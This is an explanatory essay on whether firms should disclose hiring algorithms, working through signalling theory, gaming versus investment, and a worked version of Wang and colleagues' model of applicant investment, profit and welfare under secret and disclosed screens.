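# Disclosing How a Hiring Algorithm Works: Effects on Applicants' Investment, Productivity and Welfare

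## What a hiring screen rewards and what an employer can disclose

A hiring screen is a rule that turns what an employer can observe about an applicant into a decision to hire, reject or pass the application on. The rule can be as simple as a required licence, but increasingly it is an algorithm that the employer or a vendor has fitted to records of earlier applicants and staff. Most firms keep the workings of such algorithms secret, as Wang, Huang and colleagues observe in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (2020), usually on the grounds that people who knew the rule would adapt to it. Applicants probably would adapt, but the case for secrecy depends on whether they would become better workers or only look like better workers.

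Nearly all large employers now use some kind of screen. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) cites a 2021 survey of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany in which 94% used automated tools to filter or rank candidates. These tools include software that only checks a résumé against the listed requirements. Algorithms that predict how well a person will fit a job are less common. In a 2020 industry survey, 41% of US firms reported using them. Firms mostly use these algorithms at the first stage, to help choose whom to interview, and rarely let them make the final decision.

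### How a screen comes to reward a trait

Most predictive screens use supervised learning. The developer supplies past cases, each with a person's features and an outcome, and the algorithm finds the weights on those features that best predict the outcome. It then applies the same weights to new applicants. Li and colleagues built such a screen for first-round interviews at a Fortune 500 firm and trained it to predict whether the firm would hire an applicant it interviewed.

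That outcome is a hire, which is not quite the same as good work. A similar gap appears in the screens that *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied across some four million applications. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and appetite for risk. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. New applicants received a score between 0 and 1, and those below 0.5 went into the "do not recommend" group, which held 41.8% of applications on average. With about 2,400 applications per position, few people in that group could expect a human to read their application. Such a screen rewards resemblance to the current staff, and an employer who uses it assumes that resemblance goes with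 performance.

Suppose a firm that hires data analysts finds in its records that those who did well were more likely to have taken a statistics course and to have listed a chess club on their résumés. The course taught them something they use every day, while the chess club added no skill they use at work but attracted people with a head for analysis. Both facts improve the prediction, so the fitting procedure gives both a positive weight and doesn't distinguish between them.

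The course is a productive feature because taking it makes an applicant more productive on the job. The chess club is a proxy feature because membership is correlated with ability, but joining doesn't raise output. Wang and colleagues call these two kinds of feature "causal" and "correlational", and their examples are education and wearing glasses. Some proxies are unfair, such as the one Li and colleagues describe in Amazon's résumé screen, which marked applicants down for the word "women", for example if they had captained a women's crew team.

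It can be hard to tell whether a feature improves applicants' skill or only indicates it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company whose screen counts contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. Either would produce the correlation in the company's records, but only in the first case would applicants who contribute more to pass the screen become more skilled. Miller and colleagues prove that designing screens that induce real improvement requires solving a causal problem of this sort. An employer who has only a good predictive model therefore does not yet know whether publishing it would lead applicants to become more skilled.

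In practice, features also don't divide so neatly into two kinds. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a candidate can prepare for an interview by learning the material or by memorising answers found online, and either may lead to an equally good interview. The same problem arises even with the statistics course, where a student can study for the exam or cheat on it.

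### What there is to disclose

"Disclosing the algorithm" can mean at least five things. Suppose the firm's screen gives 4 points for the statistics course, 3 for the chess club and 3 for a year's experience, and passes anyone with 6 points or more.

The firm might reveal only that it uses an algorithm, without saying what the algorithm rewards. It might also name the features, or give their weights as well, so that applicants learn that the course counts for more than the club. If it publishes the cutoff too, applicants' incentives depend on how many points they already have. An applicant with a year's experience has 3 points and needs only 3 more, so they can buy a chess club subscription and skip the course. An applicant without experience can pass only with both, and so has a reason to take the course.

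Finally, the firm might tell applicants their own scores. A single score shows applicants where they stand but not how to raise it, though many scores and decisions together reveal more about the rule. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) note that outsiders can often work out a rule from its results, which is one reason they do not regard secrecy as a robust defence. Kleinberg and Raghavan also object that a secret rule is unfair because it favours insiders who know how the system works.

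In most of the economic models, disclosure means something close to full disclosure. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, the decision-maker publishes the entire classifier before anyone responds. Wang and colleagues use a two-feature model to compare a secret screen with a disclosed one. Under disclosure, the firm announces the proxy feature and the probability of hiring an applicant with each combination of features. Applicants could then calculate their own scores, so telling them their scores would add nothing.

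Even when the screen in that model is secret, applicants know that the firm uses an algorithm and that it counts education and some proxy. They just don't know which proxy. A real employer that now says nothing tells applicants less than this. Many real disclosures also reveal much less than the model's full disclosure. For instance, the right to an explanation that Wang and colleagues cite from the European Union's data protection regulation does not necessarily require publishing a formula.

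### Signalling

The idea that applicants choose their features anticipating what an employer will infer from them is older than hiring algorithms. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, modeled an employer who cannot observe productivity before hiring and has to infer it from visible traits. Spence used "indices" for visible traits a person cannot change, such as age, and "signals" for those a person can change by spending money, time or effort, such as education. A signal can reveal ability only if able people need to spend less to acquire it. If everyone has to spend the same amount, people facing the same wage offers will make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

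In Spence's numerical example, low-ability workers produce 1 and high-ability workers produce 2. Education adds nothing to output, and each unit costs a low-ability worker 1 but a high-ability worker only ½. The employer believes that workers with at least 1.5 units of education have high ability and the rest have low ability, and it pays each worker a wage equal to the output it expects from them.

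| Type | Cost of 1.5 units | Wage minus cost, with education | Wage without education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 1.5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| High ability | 0.75 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 1 |

Only high-ability workers are better off getting the education, so the employer's belief proves correct. This is an equilibrium because no one gains by changing their choice alone, and it is a separating equilibrium because the two types end up with different features. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also work. Low-ability workers would meet a requirement below 1, and high-ability workers would not meet one above 2.

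The outcome changes if the requirement stays at 1.5 but the employer holds a different belief about people without education. Suppose half of all workers are of high ability, and the employer believes that people without education are an ordinary mixture worth 1.5 on average. A high-ability worker then nets 1.25 with education and 1.5 without, so neither type gets an education. This is called pooling, because the employer can't tell the types apart. The employer also never sees an educated worker, so it has no evidence against its belief about them. Both types net 1.5, which is more than the 1 and 1.25 that low- and high-ability workers netted under separation. Spence also found a worse form of pooling, in which everyone gets a small amount of education because the employer takes its absence as proof of low ability, and the requirement persists even though the employer learns nothing from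 it.

Spence described equilibrium as a loop in which the employer forms beliefs, applicants respond to the resulting offers, and data on the people hired then confirm or contradict those beliefs. An employer who retrains a screen on each new cohort follows much the same loop. But Spence's employer adjusts the wage to the signal, whereas an employer using a screen usually decides who gets a job at a wage already fixed.

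Chess club membership fails Spence's test because a subscription costs the same whatever an applicant's talent for statistics. Membership can inform the employer only while applicants do not know that it counts, because it then behaves like an index, a trait people happen to have. Once the employer discloses the proxy, it becomes a signal that anyone can buy at the same low price.

The statistics course also differs from education in Spence's example in that it makes people better at the job. In Weiss's *A Sorting-cum-Learning Model of Education* (1983), schooling both raises output and reveals ability. As Weiss explained in *Human Capital vs. Signalling Explanations of Wages* (1995), students in such models are rewarded for an extra year of school both for what they learned and for what employers infer from it, so their private gain can exceed the gain in output.

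Spence's numbers can illustrate the change, though Weiss's own model is richer. Suppose the 1.5 units of education also add 0.3 to anyone's output. An educated worker whom the employer takes to be of high ability now earns 2.3. A low-ability worker would net only 0.8 from education, less than the wage of 1 available without it, so education still separates the two groups, and output is higher than before. If education adds between 0.5 and 1, only some low-ability workers acquire it. If it adds 1.2, everyone does, even when the employer pays educated workers only their average output of 2.7. Education then reveals nothing about ability, yet each worker produces 1.2 more. An employer can therefore lose information and still have a more productive workforce. Spence's basic example rules this out by assuming that education does not affect output.

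Whether a given course raises productivity needs separate evidence. Weiss drew on work by the economist Joseph Altonji, who followed Americans who graduated from high school in 1972. Holding years of schooling fixed, Altonji found that an average load of courses had no positive effect on their wages more than a decade later. Employers may well have been rewarding schooling for reasons other than what the courses taught.

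### Goodhart's law, and what it leaves out

Employers who defend secrecy are appealing to Goodhart's law, whether or not they use the name. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, proposed that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Hardt and colleagues give an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, but if a school selected on it, parents could fill the attic with unread books.

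Suppose half the applicants have high ability, and 70% of them belong to a chess club, compared with 30% of the rest. Then 70% of club members have high ability. Once the firm publishes the rule and everyone joins, that share falls to 50%, the same as in the whole pool, so membership no longer predicts ability.

Job application letters have lost value as a signal in a similar way, though because AI made them easier to write, not because anyone disclosed how they were judged. The letters were also read by employers hiring freelancers, not by algorithms. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether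 the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52% after a platform introduced an AI writing tool, and that employers turned to work histories instead.

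Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. The most able fifth of workers won jobs 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers were almost as well off, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. Employers can therefore lose this information without much harm, at least where workers compete as hard on price as they do on that platform, but an employer who pays a fixed wage does not get that saving.

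Goodhart's law concerns the measure. It does not say what becomes of the people measured, and for an employer that is half the matter. Applicants who learn the rule may respond by gaming, which changes a feature to please the screen and leaves their productivity where it was, or by investment, costly effort that acquires a productive feature. Miller and colleagues make the distinction exact by comparing average true quality before and after people respond to the rule:

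improvement = average quality after the response − average quality before it.

A rule counts as inducing improvement if the difference is positive, and as inducing gaming otherwise. Because the difference is an average, a rule with a positive difference may still lead many individuals to game it, for example by joining chess clubs.

The answer also depends on how hard the features are to change, not only on which ones the rule uses. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the screen uses only a non-causal feature and people improve anyway, because changing that feature together with a causal one is easier than changing it alone. A ranking in data-analysis competitions might work like this, if learning statistics were the easiest way to climb it. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that applicants can change the proxy only by gaming, which makes their test of disclosure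 stricter.

In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people choose between manipulation, which is easier but may fail, and improvement, which is harder but certain to work. When improvement is fairly easy, many choose it, though those already close to the cutoff still prefer to manipulate. When improvement is very hard, everyone who responds at all manipulates. Moving the cutoff changes who manipulates and who improves, but not this general pattern.

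For the firm with the statistics course and the chess club, disclosure could therefore produce both gaming and investment, even in the same applicant. The club will lose its value as a predictor. Whether this leaves the firm worse off depends on how many applicants then take the course, which ones take it, and how much it improves their work.

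## How applicants invest under a secret and a disclosed screen

Whether disclosure leads more people to take the statistics course depends on how much the course adds to their chance of getting the job. Wang and colleagues analyze this in a model with one productive feature and one proxy. The model appeared in a 2020 preprint and in *Management Science* in 2023. Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics* (2024), contains a later version with full proofs.

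### The model

An employer offers a job at a fixed wage R. A share θ of the applicants have high ability and the rest have low ability, which the employer cannot see. High ability adds α to a worker's output and the productive feature adds β:

output = α (if of high ability) + β (if the worker has the productive feature).

A low-ability worker without the feature therefore produces nothing. For example, let the wage be 1, the share of applicants with high ability be 40%, α be 2 and β be 0.5. A high-ability worker who has taken the statistics course then produces 2.5, and a low-ability worker who has taken it produces 0.5.

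The course costs a high-ability applicant C_H and a low-ability applicant C_L, where C_H is the smaller. This is the same cost advantage that Spence assumed. The proxy, by contrast, costs both types the same and almost nothing. Before anyone games it, a share λ of high-ability applicants and 1 − λ of low-ability applicants have it, with λ at least one half. If λ is 0.7, as for the chess club in the earlier example, a hundred applicants divide like this:

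| | High ability | Low ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the chess club | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| Not in the club | 12 | 42 | 54 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

According to Wang, some applicants lack a feature that anyone could acquire freely because there are many such features and applicants don't know which one counts. They try as many as they can, and able applicants are more likely to hit on the right one. Assuming that the proxy is so easy to acquire also gives the employer the strongest possible reason for secrecy, because everyone will copy it once they know about it.

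Under a secret screen, applicants can't tell whether they have the proxy it uses, but they know how strongly that proxy correlates with ability. A high-ability applicant, for example, estimates a 70% chance of having it. Applicants of the same ability therefore all face the same decision.

Under a secret screen, applicants decide whether to invest, and the employer then looks at their features and decides whom to hire. Under a disclosed screen, the employer first publishes its hiring rule, but in the main version of the model it is not committed to following that rule. Either way, the employer hires people with a given combination of features only if their average output covers the wage. For people without the course, at least R/α of them must have high ability, or 50% in the example. For people with the course, the required share is only (R − β)/α, or 25%, because the course itself adds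 β to each person's output.

In the model, the employer can hire as many people as it likes. This assumption doesn't hold for a firm with ten vacancies and a thousand applicants, where one applicant's chances depend on how many others are good enough. The model fits better where the screen decides who advances to a next stage with plenty of room, or where the firm is always hiring.

### What the assumptions rule out

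Wang and colleagues restrict α and β so that the proxy is worth using while it is secret and the productive feature matters once the proxy is disclosed.

| Assumption | In the example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| β < R < α | 0.5 < 1 < 2 | Hiring someone known to have low ability, or rejecting someone known to have high ability |
| α > R[θλ + (1 − θ)(1 − λ)]/(θλ) | α > 1.64 | Rejecting people who have the proxy when nobody has invested |
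| α < R/θ | α < 2.5 | Hiring everyone when nobody has invested and all look alike |
| β > R − θα | β > 0.2 | Rejecting everyone when all have invested and all look alike |
| β < R − θ(1 − λ)α/[θ(1 − λ) + (1 − θ)λ] | β < 0.56 | Hiring people without the proxy when everyone has invested |

If none of the hundred applicants takes the course, the 46 club members produce 56 and cost 46 in wages, so they are worth hiring as a group. Hiring the whole pool would lose money, because it would produce 80 and cost 100. If everyone takes the course, the whole pool produces 130 and becomes worth hiring. But the 54 applicants outside the club would produce only 51, slightly less than their wages, so an employer who can still tell them apart from members would turn them away.

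The limits on β matter most for what follows. Wang shows that if β is above the upper limit, then under secrecy the employer hires anyone who has taken the course, with or without the proxy. If β is below the lower limit, which includes Spence's case of education that adds nothing to output, then under disclosure the employer can no longer hire everyone who invests, and some low-ability applicants stop investing. In the example, disclosure can lead everyone to take the course and get hired only if the course adds at least a fifth of the wage to output. That is a large effect for one statistics course, though a smaller one would be enough if low-ability workers produced something to begin with.

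### Why secrecy weakens the incentive to invest

Suppose the course costs high-ability applicants 0.5 and low-ability applicants 0.8. The screen is secret and nobody has taken the course, so the employer hires the club members.

Neither type of applicant takes the course, because it costs more than the most they could gain. A high-ability applicant has a 70% chance of the job without it, so the course can raise that to 100% at best, a gain worth 0.3, but costs 0.5. A low-ability applicant has a 30% chance without it and could gain at most 0.7, but the course costs 0.8.

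Now the employer discloses the proxy and everyone joins the club. Membership no longer predicts anything, and the average applicant is not worth hiring without the course. The employer hires every applicant who takes the course and no one else. Taking it therefore raises an applicant's expected pay by the full wage, which is more than the course costs either type, so everyone takes it.

Disclosure removes an advantage that high-ability applicants had been getting without having to invest. That advantage had reduced the gain from investing, and had reduced it most for the applicants who could invest most easily. In the model, the course itself stays the same and applicants knew all along that it counted. In practice, disclosure might also tell applicants for the first time that an employer values the course, which would be a further reason to expect more investment.

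The effect also depends on what applicants believe about the proxy. Wang considers applicants who misjudge λ, for instance by thinking it is 0.9 when it is really 0.7. High-ability applicants would then think they could gain only 0.1 from the course and would be even less inclined to take it. Low-ability applicants would think they could gain 0.9 and would be more inclined to take it. Wang concludes that, on the whole, overrating the secret proxy reduces investment.

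Daley and Green (2014) found a similar effect in *Market signaling with grades*, before anyone applied it to algorithms. They studied people who can send a costly signal, such as a further degree, to an employer who also sees a noisy grade correlated with ability. In Spence's model the grade would be irrelevant, because the costly signal already reveals who is able. Daley and Green found that if the grade is informative enough compared with the difference in signalling costs between the types, equilibria in which the types separate fail standard tests of stability. With two types, everyone then sends the same signal if high types are common enough, and otherwise the types separate only in part.

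The reason is much the same as with the chess club. Able students can rely on their grades, so they have less need of the extra degree. Wang notes that weaker students come to want it more because it draws attention away from their grades. *Signaling to Experts* has a related result, in which some able workers also skip education when firms can partly judge their ability directly.

A secret proxy is like a grade that nobody can alter, and disclosing it is rather like abolishing grades. Some business schools have come close to abolishing grades by hiding them from recruiters. In *The Surprising Importance of Grades*, a Kellogg Insight article on an earlier version of the research, Green predicts that students at such schools will spend more on other ways of proving themselves, which Green considers a waste. In Wang and colleagues' model, the extra effort also makes people better at the job,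 so whether it is wasteful depends on the size of β.

### Five patterns under a secret screen

The example with costs of 0.5 and 0.8 is one case. In each of the two groups, everyone, no one or only some may invest, which gives nine combinations. Wang and colleagues rule out four and find the costs at which each of the other five can be an equilibrium. When only some members of a group invest, members must be equally well off whether or not they invest, because otherwise they would all make the same choice.

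Nobody invests, and the employer hires everyone with the proxy, so a high-ability applicant expects λR without investing. Wang and colleagues assume that an employer who unexpectedly met someone with the productive feature would believe that person had high ability and hire them. Investing would then give a high-ability applicant R − C_H, so high-ability applicants don't invest if C_H is at least (1 − λ)R. Low-ability applicants expect (1 − λ)R without investing and would get R − C_L by investing, so C_L must be at least λR for them not to invest.

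Under full separation, only high-ability applicants invest. The productive feature then identifies ability perfectly, so the employer hires exactly the applicants who have that feature. The wage must cover the cost of investing for high-ability applicants but not for low-ability ones, so C_H is at most R and C_L is at least R.

Everyone invests, so the productive feature no longer distinguishes applicants, and the employer hires only investors who have the proxy. A low-ability applicant who invests is hired with probability 1 − λ, and so invests only if C_L is at most (1 − λ)R. High-ability applicants also invest, because they have a higher chance of being hired and lower costs.

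Some high-ability applicants invest and no low-ability ones do. The employer hires all the investors, since it knows they have high ability. As high-ability applicants leave the group that relies on the proxy alone, that group gets worse, until the employer is indifferent about hiring from it and hires only a fraction p. High-ability applicants must do equally well either way:

R − C_H = λpR, so p = (R − C_H)/(λR).

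Because p cannot exceed 1, C_H must be at least (1 − λ)R. Low-ability applicants must prefer to stay out, which means that (1 − λ)pR is at least R − C_L. Putting in the value of p gives, for C_L below R,

(R − C_H)/(R − C_L) ≥ λ/(1 − λ).

If C_L is at least R, low-ability applicants never invest. In the example, 36% of high-ability applicants would invest. This leaves 18 high-ability and 18 low-ability club members without the course, and the employer is indifferent at this 50% share of high-ability applicants.

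All high-ability applicants invest and some low-ability ones do. Anyone who hasn't invested must have low ability, so the employer rejects them. It hires investors who have the proxy and a fraction s of investors who don't. Low-ability applicants are indifferent when

[(1 − λ) + λs]R = C_L.

As s goes from 0 to 1, this covers every C_L from (1 − λ)R to R. The share of low-ability applicants who invest must make the employer indifferent about investors without the proxy, so it doesn't depend on the cost. In the example, this share is 86%.

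| Pattern, with Wang and colleagues' case number | Costs at which it can be an equilibrium | With R = 1 and λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody invests | C_H ≥ (1 − λ)R and C_L ≥ λR | C_H ≥ 0.3 and C_L ≥ 0.7 |
| 2. Only high-ability applicants invest | C_H ≤ R and C_L ≥ R | C_H ≤ 1 and C_L ≥ 1 |
| 3. Everyone invests | C_L ≤ (1 − λ)R | C_L ≤ 0.3 |
| 4. Some high-ability applicants invest, no low-ability ones do | (1 − λ)R ≤ C_H ≤ R, and either C_L ≥ R or (R − C_H)/(R − C_L) ≥ λ/(1 − λ) | 0.3 ≤ C_H ≤ 1, and either C_L ≥ 1 or (1 − C_H)/(1 − C_L) ≥ 2.33 |
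| 5. All high-ability applicants invest, some low-ability ones do | (1 − λ)R ≤ C_L ≤ R | 0.3 ≤ C_L ≤ 1 |

In three of the remaining four combinations, low-ability applicants invest more than high-ability ones. These can't last, because the employer would rather hire people who had not invested, and then nobody would pay for the course. In the fourth, some members of each group invest. Wang and colleagues rule this out too, but their argument has a gap that matters at moderate costs.

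### Choosing between equilibria

The cost ranges overlap. Suppose the course costs high-ability applicants 0.5 and low-ability applicants 1.2. Three of the patterns are then equilibria:

| Pattern under a secret screen | High-ability applicant's expected wage minus cost | Low-ability applicant's expected wage minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody invests | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Some high-ability applicants invest | 0.50 | 0.21 |
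| All high-ability applicants invest | 0.50 | 0 |

High-ability applicants can get stuck in the last of these. If all the others take the course, the employer treats skipping it as proof of low ability, so each of them has to take it too. They would all be better off if none of them took it.

Wang and colleagues assume that applicants end up in the equilibrium that both types like best, which here is the one where nobody invests. They first discard any equilibrium that fails the intuitive criterion, a test that Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. Under this test, an employer who sees an unexpected choice should not attribute it to a type that could not have gained from it. Among the equilibria that remain, there is always one that both types prefer.

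Wang assumes the outcome applicants prefer because they move first. But Wang says elsewhere that there are many applicants and they cannot coordinate, which is why no single applicant can influence the employer's rule. Applicants who can't coordinate may well stay in a pattern they all dislike. The employer would much rather have all the high-ability applicants invest, which was already a possible outcome under the secret screen. If that outcome occurs, disclosure changes nothing at these costs.

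Daley and Green's result gives some independent support for the assumption, because full separation breaks down in their model when grades are informative. But their signal can take many levels, while the course is all or nothing, so the result doesn't apply directly.

### Three patterns under a disclosed screen

Once everyone has the proxy, the employer can tell applicants apart only by whether they have the productive feature. If we again assume that the employer takes an unexpected investor to have high ability, investing raises either type's chance of getting the job from 0 to 1, so each type invests if its cost is below the wage, R. If both costs are above R, nobody invests and the employer hires no one. If only C_L is above R, only high-ability applicants invest, and they get the jobs. If both costs are below R, everyone invests and the employer hires them all, which is worthwhile because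 β is above its lower limit.

It is no longer possible for only part of a group to invest. If only some high-ability applicants invested, the employer would have to be indifferent about hiring people without the course. That requires 50% of those people to have high ability, but at most 40% would. If all high-ability applicants and only some low-ability ones invested, the employer would have to be indifferent about hiring people with the course. That requires exactly 25% of them to have high ability, but at least 40% would. The two groups also cannot both be split, because investing now raises everyone's chances by the same amount, and that gain cannot equal two different costs.

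The table shows what disclosure changes by setting these results beside the patterns that applicants prefer among the five under a secret screen. The labels in the first column are from Wang and colleagues, and the costs are for a wage of 1 and λ = 0.7.

| Region | Example costs (C_H, C_L) | Secret screen | Disclosed screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1: both costs above 1 | 1.1, 1.3 | Nobody invests | Nobody invests |
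| N2: C_H below 0.3, C_L above 1 | 0.2, 1.2 | Only high-ability applicants invest | Only high-ability applicants invest |
| N3: both costs below 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2 | Everyone invests | Everyone invests |
| C4: C_H from 0.3 to 1, C_L above 1 | 0.5, 1.2 | Nobody invests | Only high-ability applicants invest |
| C1: C_H from 0.3 to 1, C_L from 0.7 to 1 | 0.5, 0.8 | Nobody invests | Everyone invests |
| C3: other costs with C_L from 0.3 to 1 | 0.2, 0.6 | All high-ability and some low-ability applicants invest | Everyone invests |

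Disclosure doesn't reduce investment in any of these regions, and in half of them it makes no difference. It has no effect when the course is so expensive that no one would take it even after losing the proxy, or so cheap that everyone takes it anyway.

The largest changes come where high-ability applicants could afford the course but had been relying on the proxy. In region C4, applicants pool on the productive feature under the secret screen and separate fully under the disclosed one. The employer loses the proxy but gains a feature that identifies ability perfectly. This is how an algorithm's predictive power can rise when a firm makes it transparent, a result Wang and colleagues state in the journal's abstract. In region C1, high- and low-ability applicants still look alike after disclosure, but all of them have taken the course.

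A more predictive proxy makes region C4 larger. If the course costs high-ability applicants 0.2 and low-ability applicants 1.2, high-ability applicants would take it under secrecy at λ = 0.7 but not at λ = 0.9, where they would gain only 0.1 from it. Region C1 shrinks, however, because a better proxy leaves low-ability applicants with a smaller chance of the job if they don't take the course. They therefore have more to gain from it, so C_L must be higher for nobody to invest.

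### Middling costs

Wang and colleagues have a seventh region, C2, which the table leaves out. There, some high-ability applicants and no low-ability ones are supposed to invest under secrecy, and everyone invests under disclosure. The region depends on the condition that keeps low-ability applicants from investing. The preprint's appendix misprints this condition, requiring (R − C_H)/(R − C_L) to be at most λ/(1 − λ) instead of at least. With the misprinted inequality, the pattern appears to hold whenever both costs lie between (1 − λ)R and λR, or between 0.3 and 0.7 in the example.

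The condition fails if investing costs high-ability applicants 0.5 and low-ability applicants 0.6. High-ability applicants are then indifferent between investing and not investing if the employer hires a fraction p = 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of applicants who have only the proxy. A low-ability applicant who doesn't invest expects 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.21. Because the employer believes that only high-ability applicants invest, a low-ability applicant who invests is certain to be hired and gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. Low-ability applicants would therefore invest, so the pattern in which only high-ability applicants invest doesn't hold. The ratio in the condition is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, below the required 2.33.

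The same is true throughout the region. In this pattern C_H is at least (1 − λ)R, so R − C_H is at most λR. The correct condition then implies that R − C_L is at most (1 − λ)R, so C_L is at least λR. But at those costs nobody investing is also an equilibrium, and Wang and colleagues show that both types prefer it. Their selection rule therefore never selects the pattern in which only some high-ability applicants invest, and region C2 is empty.

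This correction comes from a recalculation using the model's own payoffs. Wang and colleagues do not make it, and Wang's 2024 dissertation still includes region C2. None of the findings in the journal's abstract depends on C2, since C1 and C4 are enough to show that disclosure can increase investment and improve prediction.

It is less clear what happens instead at costs of 0.5 and 0.6. Under the bounds that Wang and colleagues give, only one of the five patterns is possible, in which all high-ability applicants and 86% of low-ability ones invest. The costs that had belonged to C2 therefore become part of C3. But two other equilibria exist at these costs, and applicants would prefer either one to this pattern.

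In one combination, some high-ability and some low-ability applicants invest. Wang and colleagues reject it. They argue that low-ability applicants pay more for the course, so they would need a better chance of being hired than high-ability applicants, and no employer would give them one. However, the increase in an applicant's chances from investing is what has to match the cost, and this increase can be larger for low-ability applicants even if their chances are still worse.

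Suppose the employer hires everyone with both features, 57.5% of those with only the proxy, 67.5% of those with only the course, and no one with neither. The course then raises a high-ability applicant's chances from 40% to 90% and a low-ability applicant's from 17% to 77%. These gains of 0.5 and 0.6 equal what the course costs each of them, so both are indifferent about taking it. If about 80% of high-ability and 68% of low-ability applicants invest, the employer is also indifferent about hiring applicants with only one feature. The argument Wang and colleagues use fails under secrecy, though it is sound under disclosure, where everyone has the proxy and the course adds the same amount to everyone's chances.

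The other possibility is that nobody invests. The table of five patterns excludes this when C_L is below λR, but only because Wang and colleagues assume the employer would believe that an unexpected investor has high ability. That belief is odd at these costs, because a high-ability applicant already expects 0.7 from the proxy and could keep at most 0.5 by taking the course, while a low-ability applicant expects 0.3 and could keep as much as 0.4. Only low-ability applicants could gain, so by the intuitive criterion the employer should believe the investor has low ability. The employer would then reject the investor, who would produce 0.5 for a wage of 1, so nobody has a reason to invest.

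| Equilibrium at costs of 0.5 and 0.6 | High-ability applicants who invest | Low-ability applicants who invest | High-ability payoff | Low-ability payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All high-ability and some low-ability applicants invest | 100% | 86% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Some of each invest | 80% | 68% | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Nobody invests | 0% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If applicants reach the equilibrium they like best, nobody takes the course while the screen is secret. This equilibrium requires the employer to reject a club member for also having taken a useful course, and readers who find that implausible may prefer one of the other two. The size of disclosure's effect depends on which equilibrium is chosen. With everyone investing after disclosure, the number of investors among a hundred applicants rises to 100 from 91 in the first equilibrium, 73 in the second and zero in the third.

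## When disclosure pays the employer, and what each type of applicant gains or loses

The employer's profit is the output of the people it hires minus their wages, and Wang and colleagues work it out for each pattern of investment. Their formulas are easier to read with a symbol for the share of applicants who have the proxy before anyone games it:

m = θλ + (1 − θ)(1 − λ).

In the running example (θ = 0.4, λ = 0.7, R = 1, α = 2 and β = 0.5), m is 46%. The table gives profit per applicant, so 0.10 means a profit of 10 from 100 applicants.

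| Who invests | Secret screen | In the example | Disclosed screen | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | θλα − mR | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| All high-ability applicants, no low-ability ones | θ(α + β − R) | 0.60 | θ(α + β − R) | 0.60 |
| Everyone | θλα − m(R − β) | 0.33 | θα + β − R | 0.30 |
| A share q of high-ability applicants, no low-ability ones | qθ(α + β − R), with q = 1 − R(1 − θ)(1 − λ)/[(α − R)θλ] | 0.21 | Not an equilibrium | |
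| All high-ability applicants, some low-ability ones | θ(α + β − R)(2λ − 1)/λ | 0.34 | Not an equilibrium | |

The employer can earn at most 0.60, when every high-ability applicant takes the course and the employer hires all of them and nobody else. Disclosure can raise profit only if it changes who takes the course, because otherwise the employer loses the proxy and gets nothing in return.

The formulas include only output and wages. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022), the study did not address privacy or competition, either of which may give a firm another reason to keep its algorithm secret. For instance, a rival could copy a published rule.

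### The example at six pairs of costs

The next table compares the two screens in each region of costs, using the equilibrium that Wang and colleagues select. Each entry gives the value under the secret screen first, then under the disclosed one. Payoffs are an applicant's expected wage minus the cost of the course. Total surplus, measured per applicant, is the employer's profit plus the payoffs of all applicants. Wages cancel out, so it equals the output of the people hired minus what all applicants spent on the course.

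| Region and costs (C_H, C_L) | Profit | High-ability payoff | Low-ability payoff | Output per hire | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4: 0.5, 1.2 | 0.10 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0 | 1.22 → 2.50 | 0.56 → 0.80 |
| C1: 0.5, 0.8 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 1.22 → 1.30 | 0.56 → 0.62 |
| C3: 0.2, 0.6 | 0.34 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0 → 0.40 | 1.54 → 1.30 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| N3: 0.1, 0.2 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.10 → 0.80 | 1.72 → 1.30 | 0.63 → 1.14 |
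| N2: 0.2, 1.2 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0 → 0 | 2.50 → 2.50 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| N1: 1.1, 1.3 | 0.10 → 0 | 0.70 → 0 | 0.30 → 0 | 1.22 → no hires | 0.56 → 0 |

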